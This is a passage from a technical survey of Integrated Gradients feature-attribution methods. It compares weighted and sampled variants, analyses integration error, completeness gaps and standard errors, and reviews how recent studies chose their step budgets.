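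The ranking tests also have weaknesses. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) point out that replacing pixels, as DiffID does, can still give the network unusual images, and that retraining, as DiffROAR does, changes the model that the attributions are meant to explain. They propose training a network to respond to a planted trigger pattern, so that the evaluator knows which pixels caused the prediction. The test then uses the attributions to choose which pixels of the triggered image to replace with clean ones. A trigger raises the score, so a filter that keeps positive evidence should be good at finding it, but this test doesn't measure integration error either.

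### Forgetting the importance weight

A more common way to change the target is to favour part of the path and never divide by the density. If a user draws positions from $q$ and simply averages the path gradients, the average converges to

$$\int_0^1 q(\alpha)\,h_i(\alpha)\,d\alpha .$$

Weighting evenly spaced gradients by a function $g(\alpha)$ has the same effect, with $g$ in place of $q$. Several published methods have this form, most of them intentionally.

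Split IG, from Miglani and colleagues, has a weight of 1 up to the 90% cut at $\alpha^*$ and 0 afterwards. It has a neat interpretation, because

$$\int_0^{\alpha^*} h_i(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

is exactly the ordinary IG attribution for a different input, the partly faded-in image at $\alpha^*$. For Inception-v3 that is on average an image at 28% of its full strength. The attributions are complete for this faint image. They leave out how the model's use of the pixels changes between the faint image and the full one.

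Integrated decision gradients, from Walker and colleagues, uses the slope of the output as the weight. With $s(\alpha) = \sum_j h_j(\alpha)$ for that slope, the target is

$$\mathrm{IDG}_i = \int_0^1 h_i(\alpha)\,s(\alpha)\,d\alpha .$$

$\mathrm{IDG}_i$ is close to what importance sampling gives if a user mistakenly leaves out the importance weights. If the output rises along the whole path, drawing positions in proportion to the slope without these weights gives $\mathrm{IDG}_i$ divided by the total output change.

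Walker and colleagues state that their method keeps the axioms of IG, including completeness and linearity, when the output never decreases along the path. This is false even for the linear model $F(x) = 2x$. With baseline 0 and input 1, both $h$ and $s$ are 2, so the attribution is 4 while the output changes by 2. In general the attributions sum to $\int s^2\,d\alpha$, so doubling the model's output quadruples them. If the output falls, as with $F(x) = -x$, the attribution is $+1$ although the output changes by $-1$.

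Their proof changes the variable of integration from the position $\alpha$ to the output value $\beta = F$. Since $d\beta = s\,d\alpha$, this turns the target into $\int h_i\,d\beta$, which they describe as a path integral in the same form as IG. But the feature's rate of change also has to change with the variable. Per unit of output, feature $i$ moves by $(x_i - x'_i)/s$, so the true path integral is

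$$\int \frac{h_i}{s}\,d\beta = \int_0^1 h_i\,d\alpha = \mathrm{IG}_i .$$

Traversing the same path at a different speed does not change IG. IDG instead averages the path gradient evenly over output levels, up to a constant factor.

They also propose a new axiom that a point where the output is flat should contribute nothing and a point where it is changing should contribute something. Their theorem states that only their method satisfies this axiom, but weights of $|s|$ or $s^2$ would satisfy it too. It is also unclear whether the axiom is desirable, since it excludes by definition the large, cancelling gradients on a plateau, which ordinary IG counts.

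### Weights that depend only on position

Kamalov, Al Falasi and Thabtah (2025), in *Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification*, let the user choose the weight $g(\alpha)$. They used $g(\alpha) = e^\alpha$ with 50 steps to explain a network that grades dementia from brain scans. This weight rises from 1 at the baseline to 2.72 at the input and averages 1.72, so a constant gradient gets 72% more attribution than under IG. A steady change in output gets 65% more attribution if it happens over the second half of the path rather than the first.

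They say a weight makes it possible to study early or late contributions and to suppress unrealistic images in the middle of the path, where a model may behave erratically. The exponential weight doesn't suppress those images, because it gives the middle more weight than the start. It also emphasizes the end of the path, which Split IG removes and where Miglani and colleagues found noisier and less faithful gradients in photo classifiers. The evidence for the exponential weight is a set of maps that highlight plausible brain regions, with no numerical comparison with ordinary IG.

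*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026), which has Kamalov and Thabtah among its authors, arrives at a position weight by another route. It draws a new baseline at a random position $t$ on the original path, computes IG from there to the input, and averages over $t$. IG from position $t$ covers only the stretch from $t$ to 1. The gradient at $\alpha$ therefore counts only when $t$ is below $\alpha$, which happens with probability $G(\alpha)$, the cumulative distribution function of the sampling density. The target is

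$$\int_0^1 G(\alpha)\,h_i(\alpha)\,d\alpha, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \int_0^1 \alpha\,h_i(\alpha)\,d\alpha \ \text{ for uniform } t .$$

The attributions sum to the output on the input minus the average output over the sampled baselines. This difference can be small when the network saturates early. If the output rose linearly to its final value by $\alpha = 0.28$ and then stayed flat, the attributions would sum to only 14% of the total output change.

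Because of this equivalence, anyone who wants this target can compute it from a single path with a fixed rule, instead of integrating a separate path for every sampled baseline. The paper confirms the faster convergence on a function of three variables, but it measures the error against the method's own target, so the test doesn't measure convergence to IG.

### Lower variance and a weaker signal

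*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* also proves that uniform sampling cuts the variance of an attribution to a third. The proof models the gradient as a smooth signal plus noise that is independent between positions. A weight $g$ multiplies the noise variance by $\int g^2$. Uniform sampling gives $g(\alpha) = \alpha$, so the factor is $\int_0^1 \alpha^2\,d\alpha = 1/3$. In simulations with 1,000 trials on each of three small functions, the measured ratios were between 0.334 and 0.339, close to the predicted value.

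But the weight shrinks the signal too. If the gradient is constant, the attribution falls to $\int_0^1\alpha\,d\alpha = 1/2$ of its IG value, while the standard deviation of the noise falls to $1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.58$ of its former value. Relative to the attribution, the noise has risen by a factor of

$$\frac{1/\sqrt3}{1/2} = \frac{2}{\sqrt3} \approx 1.155 .$$

The simulations include this case, since one of the three functions is linear. For that function, the measured variance ratio of 0.336 implies about 16% more relative noise. Multiplying every IG attribution by 0.58 would also cut the variance to about a third, without changing the relative noise.

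When the gradient is constant, no position weight gives lower relative noise than IG. The relative noise for a weight $g$ is then proportional to $\sqrt{\int g^2}\,/\int g$, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is smallest when $g$ is constant. For other gradients, the best weight has the same shape as the signal. If the signal grows in proportion to $\alpha$, path sampling lowers the relative noise by 13%. If the signal is confined to the first half of the path, as in the one-variable example, path sampling makes the relative noise 2.3 times as large. The image classifiers of Miglani and colleagues, whose scores rise early, look more like the second case, although individual pixels may behave differently.

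The rapid gradient fluctuations described as "noise" are part of the exact IG integral, because a trained network is a fixed function. Suppressing them may produce a better explanation, but it doesn't reduce the error from using a limited number of gradients.

### A complete attribution with a different target

A method can change the target and still pass the completeness check. The newest example is entropy-regularised IG, or ERIG, from Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. At each step along the path, ERIG takes the change in the model's output and divides it among the features according to

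$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)},$$

where $g_i$ is the partial derivative for feature $i$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the credit spreads. With a very large $\tau$, every feature gets the same share, and with a small one the feature with the steepest derivative gets nearly everything. Myana and colleagues found that $\tau = 3$ worked well on several networks.

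The shares add up to 1 at every step, so the attributions always sum to the output change. They can still be far from IG's attributions. For $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, IG assigns all the attribution to the first feature. With $\tau = 3$, ERIG assigns it 58% and assigns the other 42% to a feature the output doesn't depend on, because a zero derivative still has a weight of $e^0 = 1$. The formula also omits the factor $x_i - x'_i$, so a pixel that doesn't change along the path gets a share too.

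The two-feature example from earlier shows how much these targets differ. Its output rises from 0 to 1 in the first tenth of the path, then stays flat because the gradients there, $0.5$ and $-0.5$, cancel.

| Target | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 1.35 | −0.35 | 1.00 |
| Split IG, 90% cut | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Integrated decision gradients | 9.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Path-weighted IG, $g = e^\alpha$ | 1.75 | −0.70 | 1.05 |
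| Path-sampled IG, uniform | 0.29 | −0.24 | 0.05 |
| ERIG, $\tau = 3$ | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

These values are exact, so using more gradients would not make them agree. The methods that ignore the plateau no longer give feature 2 a negative attribution, and the two that put more weight on the end of the path make feature 2's attribution larger relative to feature 1's.

### Reasons to want a different target

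The strongest evidence for leaving out the plateau comes from comparing pixel rankings. Miglani and colleagues removed pixels from the top and from the bottom of each ranking and measured the area between the two output curves, where a larger area means a better ranking. They also measured sensitivity, the largest relative change in the attributions among ten slightly perturbed copies of the image.

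| Network | Ranking area, IG | Ranking area, Split IG | Sensitivity, IG | Sensitivity, Split IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.249 | 0.284 | 0.571 | 0.534 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.146 | 0.171 | 0.807 | 0.771 |
| VGG-19 | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.712 | 0.597 |

The ranking improved by 11% to 17%, and sensitivity fell by 5% to 16%. Gradients from beyond the cut did worse than full IG on both measures for every network. Miglani and colleagues suggest looking at the output and the gradients along the path, and comparing the two attributions when the plateau contributes a lot. They don't recommend replacing IG outright.

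Walker and colleagues found larger gains by weighting with the slope. On 5,000 ImageNet images, their method beat IG in all twelve combinations of three networks and four ranking tests. With ResNet-101, the insertion score rose from 0.498 to 0.592 and the deletion score fell from 0.181 to 0.108. They also tested the sampler separately. Changing the target integral while keeping even spacing improved insertion by 0.033 and deletion by 0.032, more than adaptive spacing alone did for ordinary IG.

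The main argument for ERIG is stability. Tiny changes to an image can alter an IG map drastically while the prediction stays the same. Across eleven networks, Myana and colleagues report attributions about 47 times as stable as those of the next-best method and about 24% better at locating the object. On the ranking tests, ERIG's average lead was only 0.44%, and ordinary IG did better on one of the three tests for ResNet-101. Stability has to be judged alongside these other results, because a map that gave every pixel the same credit would be perfectly stable but useless. Myana and colleagues note a similar trade-off in ERIG, where raising $\tau$ makes the weights less sensitive to the gradients but also less effective at distinguishing features.

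All of this supports using the alternative targets to find and rank the pixels that matter. It gives weaker support for treating their values as contributions to the output, which IG's definition provides. A user can compute both IG and an alternative from one stored set of path gradients, each with its own weights, because Split IG, the path-weighted methods and integrated decision gradients all use gradients from the same straight line as IG. With the sign filter, a user can also get the unfiltered result by averaging the stored attributions from every baseline, without computing more gradients.

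## How can you tell whether an estimate is accurate enough?

Numerical error is the difference between an estimate and the integral it approximates. Users can't compute it directly without the exact integral, so they have to look for signs of it in the gradients they already have, or compute more gradients and see whether the estimate changes. In ordinary IG, the exact attributions sum to the change in the model's output between the baseline and the input, so users can also compare the sum of the estimated attributions with that change.

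### What the completeness gap measures

The completeness gap compares the estimates with that change, so it is the sum of the errors $e_i$ in the single features:

$$\text{gap} = \sum_{i=1}^n e_i .$$

This holds for any positions and weights, although the proof in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* covers only Riemann sums. The paper concludes that the gap is a reasonable proxy for integration error, but the errors in individual features can be far larger than the gap if they cancel in the sum.

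How well the gap reflects the features' errors depends on how those errors are related. All features share the same path points, so their errors are rarely independent. When a sample has too few points on a plateau where positive and negative gradients cancel, the errors cancel too and the gap stays small. If the errors were independent and centred on zero, the typical gap would equal the typical length of the error vector, because the variances add.

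A large gap still proves that the user took too few gradients or made a mistake, such as forgetting the importance weights. A small gap, like those Swain and Singhi reported for RiemannOpt, shows only that the sum is accurate.

### A gap that is always zero

The check fails completely under a density proportional to the output change. Suppose the output rises along the whole path, at the rate $s(\alpha) = \sum_i h_i(\alpha)$, and the user samples from $q = s/[F(x)-F(x')]$. The attributions from a single draw then add up to

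$$\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{h_i(\alpha)}{q(\alpha)} = s(\alpha)\,\frac{F(x)-F(x')}{s(\alpha)} = F(x) - F(x').$$

The gap is zero for every sample, even with $m = 1$, whatever the errors in single features.

An estimate can have zero gap and still be inaccurate. For $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 + 2x_2 - x_2^2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the exact attributions are $(1, 1)$. The path gradient is $(2\alpha,\ 2-2\alpha)$, which always sums to 2, so the output-change density is uniform. A single draw at $\alpha = 0.1$ gives $(0.2, 1.8)$, which also sums to 2, so the gap is zero. With $m$ draws, each attribution has a typical error of $0.58/\sqrt m$, and the gap is still zero. Fixed rules have the same problem on this path. For example, a right Riemann sum with one step gives $(2, 0)$.

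A density built from a few forward passes follows the output only roughly, and mixing in a uniform density makes the match worse, so in practice the gap won't be exactly zero. The gap can still be much smaller than the errors in individual features.

### Standard errors

Random draws come with their own error estimate. If $y_{ik} = h_i(\alpha_k)/q(\alpha_k)$ is the value that draw $k$ gives for feature $i$, the standard error for independent draws is

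$$\mathrm{SE}_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{k=1}^m \bigl(y_{ik} - \widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i\bigr)^2}.$$

Computing the standard error takes no extra gradients, only a running total of squares for each feature. If the variance is finite and $m$ is reasonably large, the true attribution lies within about two standard errors of the estimate 95% of the time. Even then, about 7,500 of the 150,528 attributions for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image would fall outside their intervals.

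To get the standard error for a word or an image region, add up its features within each draw and apply the formula to those sums, because the features' errors are correlated. Ranking two pixels requires the standard error of their difference. Standard errors also help to set the budget. If an attribution has a standard error of 12% after 50 gradients, getting it down to 5% takes about $50 \times (12/5)^2 = 288$ gradients in total.

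The formula needs changing when the samples are not independent draws from one density. A defensive mixture with fixed counts takes $m_u$ draws from the uniform density and $m_0$ from the other density. The formula then includes the difference between the two groups' means in the variance, which overstates the total variance about eightfold in the two-feature example with a 20% uniform share. The correct estimate is $(m_u v_u + m_0 v_0)/m^2$, where $v_u$ and $v_0$ are the sample variances within each group.

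For stratified points with one draw per cell, the simplest way to estimate the error is to repeat the whole run with new seeds and average the results. The standard deviation between runs, divided by the square root of the number of runs, gives the standard error of that average. With five runs, a 95% interval needs 2.78 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. Splitting a fixed budget this way also increases the error. The average of five stratified runs of 10 gradients has five times the typical error of one run of 50 if the path gradient is smooth, and 2.2 times if the error comes from a single jump. It therefore makes more sense to repeat runs on a few test inputs than for every explanation.

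New seeds can't reveal a mistake that every run shares, such as a density that is zero on part of the path.

### Samples that miss part of the path

A standard error is calculated from the spread of the sampled values. If no sample lands in a region where the gradient is very different, the estimate is wrong and its standard error is too small, because both leave out that region.

This table shows three ways for 20 independent draws to go wrong in the two-feature example, where the output rises over the first tenth of the path and then stays flat:

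| Density and sample | Length of error | Standard error | Completeness gap | Mean weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, no draws in first tenth | 0.86 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20 |
| Output change with 10% uniform share, no draws on plateau | 0.58 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 20 |
| Output change alone | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 20 |

The sample in the top row occurs in 12% of runs with the uniform density, and the one in the middle row occurs in 15% of runs with the mixture. Every run with the bottom row's density gives the result shown there. The standard error is zero in each row because all of that row's draws return the same vector.

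The mean importance weight is a useful check that requires no gradients. If the sampling density $q$ covers the whole path, the weights $1/q$ average 1, because $\int_0^1 \frac{1}{q}\,q\,d\alpha = 1$. If $q$ is zero somewhere, they average the fraction of the path that $q$ covers. A mean weight of 0.11 therefore suggests that the sample represents only about a tenth of the path. With a uniform density every weight is 1, so this check is uninformative and the user has to rely on the gap.

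The effective sample size does not detect any of the three failures. It measures only how uneven the weights are, so 20 draws with equal weights get the maximum value even if they are crowded into one region. A low value shows that a few draws carry most of the weight. The largest values of $\|h(\alpha_k)\|/q(\alpha_k)$ are more informative, since a draw can have a large weight but a tiny gradient. If one draw supplies a third of the total, another run without such a draw could give a very different estimate.

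If each independent draw has probability $p$ of landing in a region, all $m$ draws miss it with probability $(1-p)^m$. Keeping that probability below 5% takes about $3/p$ draws, or 150 when $p$ is 2%. With 100 draws, stratified sampling is certain to hit a region with the same $p$ if the region is a single unbroken interval. In the middle row of the table, taking exactly two of the 20 draws from the uniform density would cut the chance of missing the plateau from 15% to 1%.

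Sampling can miss part of the gradient without any of these numbers showing it. Suppose the path gradient also contained a spike of $(100, -100)$ over 1% of the path. The spike would add $(1, -1)$ to the attributions without changing the output anywhere along the path. Fifty uniform draws would miss it 61% of the time. The gap, standard errors and weights would then be the same as if the spike didn't exist, so only sampling more points could reveal it.

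### Doubling the budget and long reference runs

A fixed rule has no random scatter, so the usual check is to compare the results with $m$ and $2m$ points. If the error falls like $1/m$, the change between the two results equals the remaining error at $2m$. If it falls like $1/m^2$, the remaining error is a third of the change. Doubling also works for independent random draws. When the user adds $m$ new draws to the first $m$, the typical change equals the typical remaining error.

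Two runs can agree by coincidence. On the two-feature path, the midpoint rule gives the first tenth a weight of 0.125 with either 8 or 16 points, so both runs produce the same attributions, which are off by 15% of the length of the IG vector. The completeness gap of 0.25 reveals this error, and doubling the points again to 32 would too.

The most direct test is to compute a reference for the same input with many more gradients, perhaps 512 or 2,048, and compare it with the estimate feature by feature. This takes too much computation to do for every explanation, but testing a few dozen inputs is enough to choose $m$ for the rest. The reference should evaluate gradients at different positions from the rule under test, such as on a shifted grid, so that the two don't share the same error.

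### How recent studies chose their budgets

The strictest rule among recent studies comes from Passigan and Kellis (2026), in *Hypothesis Generation and Semantic Attribution in Inverse Perturbation Modeling*. Their network looks at a cell's gene activity before and after a change and predicts which gene was knocked out. They compared Gauss–Legendre results with 16 and 32 points, and went on to 64 or 128 if necessary. They accepted a result $\widehat V_{2m}$ if

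$$\sum_i \bigl|\widehat V_{2m,i} - \widehat V_{m,i}\bigr| \;\le\; 10^{-5} + 10^{-3}\sum_i \bigl|\widehat V_{2m,i}\bigr| .$$

The calculation stopped if the test still failed at 128 points. Completeness was also checked, but it was not the only test because errors can cancel in a total. Taking absolute values feature by feature prevents this cancellation. But the limit applies to the whole array of attributions, so a feature that holds 0.1% of the total could still change by its full size without failing the test.

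In the four cases listed, 32 points were enough in three and 64 in the other. The network in these cases uses smooth activations, which suit Gauss–Legendre quadrature. The 16-point and 32-point rules share no positions, so comparing them takes 48 gradients.

*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* tested rankings as well as values. For a small digit classifier, it compared the strongest 10, 100 and 1,000 routes through one hidden unit with those from a 512-step reference. With 64 steps, more than 90% of the routes matched the reference on the vast majority of images.

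In the same experiment, the 8-step estimate missed a region on 179 of the 1,012 images, even though the completeness gap was already below 1% of the output change. Every route had an estimated contribution of exactly zero on those images because the hidden unit was off at all eight positions, but a finer grid found places where it was on. The paper leaves these images out of the ranking comparison at 8 steps, which makes that setting look better than it was.

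A larger model, a vision transformer, needed more steps. The paper used 512, which reduced the gap for the average over one class of photographs to 0.2% of the output change, from 1.8% at 128 steps. Even these figures may understate the error, because errors with opposite signs on different images also cancel in a class average.

*GNN-VIEW* uses only four steps because its weather-model explanations have to appear quickly in an interactive tool. Those steps recovered 99.42% of the output change for a single temperature forecast during Hurricane Laura, and 98.8% for precipitation in the same storm. The ranking of the top ten inputs for temperature was almost the same as with 64 steps. But on the 50 forecasts with the largest errors, the median recovery was 96%, and the shortfall sometimes exceeded 5%. The paper recommends eight steps to users with a graphics processor. Developers use the tool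 to investigate failed forecasts, so the forecasts they care about most may need more steps.

The paper also correlated the attributions at $m$ steps with those at $2m$ and found that the attributions seemed to stabilise after four steps. The completeness gap can reveal an error that multiplies every attribution by the same factor, which a correlation can't detect.

Comparing groups may require less accuracy in each explanation. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained language models to make choices for fictional characters and asked the models to report the preferences behind those choices. To test whether models that reported accurately used the same weights for both tasks, they gradually switched on a small set of added weights, integrated the gradient along the way, and measured how similar the attributions for the two tasks were.

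| Integration steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in similarity, accurate minus inaccurate models | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

They used seven steps and describe the estimate as stable from four. That is fair if the conclusion is only that the groups differ, since every 95% interval from four steps on excludes zero. But the estimated difference was also similar at two and three steps, and it then tripled. The intervals reflect variation between the 32 pairs of models, not integration error, and the table doesn't show whether any single attribution had converged.

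The necessary budget therefore depends on the question as well as the model. On models where someone has checked, four steps can be enough to list the main inputs to a forecast or to show that two groups differ. They wouldn't justify claiming that one input contributed 12% rather than 10%.

### A short procedure

For importance sampling on a new model, these steps put the cheap checks to use without relying on any one of them:

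1. Decide what the attributions are for, such as a top-ten list, the sign of one feature or the total for a region, and how much error that use can tolerate.
2. Compute a long reference run for a few dozen inputs, including some that the model gets wrong. Choose an $m$ at which the result from step 1 reliably agrees with the reference.
3. Check that $q$ stays above a positive minimum along the whole path.
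4. For each explanation, record the completeness gap and the mean weight. Investigate if the gap is larger than the tolerance or if the mean weight is further from 1 than chance would explain.
5. Compute standard errors for the features or groups that matter, with the formula that fits the sampling design, and look at the largest weighted gradients.
6. If a check fails, start again with twice as many fresh draws. Adding draws until the numbers look good can bias the result.

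With a fixed rule, comparing $m$ and $2m$ points replaces the standard errors.

### An accurate integral can still be a poor explanation

Insertion and deletion scores can't replace these checks, because they test the order of the attributions, not how close the estimate is to its target. In the two-feature example, the truncated estimate $(0.9, 0.1)$ ranks the features the same way as the exact attributions $(1.35, -0.35)$, so it gets the same score despite an error of 46%. A tiny error can also swap two pixels with nearly equal attributions and change the score.

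*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* compares ordinary IG with exact attributions. Its graph networks contain only polynomial operations, so eight Gauss–Legendre points give the exact integral up to rounding. When the researchers removed or kept the highest-ranked nodes, ordinary IG with 50 steps scored nearly the same as the exact attributions. Such tests can barely detect the remaining error once an estimate is reasonably close.

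Using more integration steps can even coincide with worse scores. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20-step IG with a single gradient multiplied by the input, on six models and two datasets. Each method ranked the words in a prompt by their influence on a language model's next word. The test then replaced the top-ranked words with zeros and measured how far the probability of the correct word fell. IG did worse in six of the twelve combinations, about equally well in five, and better in one.

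They suspect that the path is the cause. Near the all-zero baseline, a language model may behave abnormally, for instance by directing much of its attention to one token regardless of that token's meaning. Averaging in gradients from that region could make the explanation worse, no matter how accurately the user computes the integral. Numerical error may also have contributed, since Wang and Atanasova chose 500 to 1,000 steps for language models.

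The scores also depend on how words are removed. When Liu and colleagues replaced words with zeros, IG scored 0.69 and the single gradient 1.56 for the smaller Gemma model on one dataset, where higher is better. When they used padding tokens instead, the same attributions scored 0.81 and 0.80. On the two Llama models, IG scored lower than the single gradient with both methods.

Passigan and Kellis also deleted individual connections from the network and compared how much its response fell with each connection's attribution. Averaged over nine cell lines, the rank correlation was 0.86 in the first layer of connections but only 0.43 in the last. A deletion is a large change to the network, while the integral adds up small changes along a path, so the two can differ even without any numerical error.

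IG also has a theoretical limit because it is complete and linear, where linear means that the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for reasonably flexible classes of models, a method with both properties can do no better than random guessing at questions about how a model behaves near an input, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output.

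You can see why with a single feature. With baseline 0 and input 1, the models $F(x) = x$ and $F(x) = 3x - 2x^2$ both go from 0 to 1, so IG is exactly 1 for both. But their slopes at the input are $+1$ and $-1$, so a small increase in $x$ raises one output and lowers the other. A more accurate estimate of the integral can't distinguish the two models. The theorem concerns the worst case, and IG may still be informative about a particular trained network. But for a specific question, such as whether a small increase in $x$ raises the output, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the model directly at changed inputs, which here takes two forward passes.
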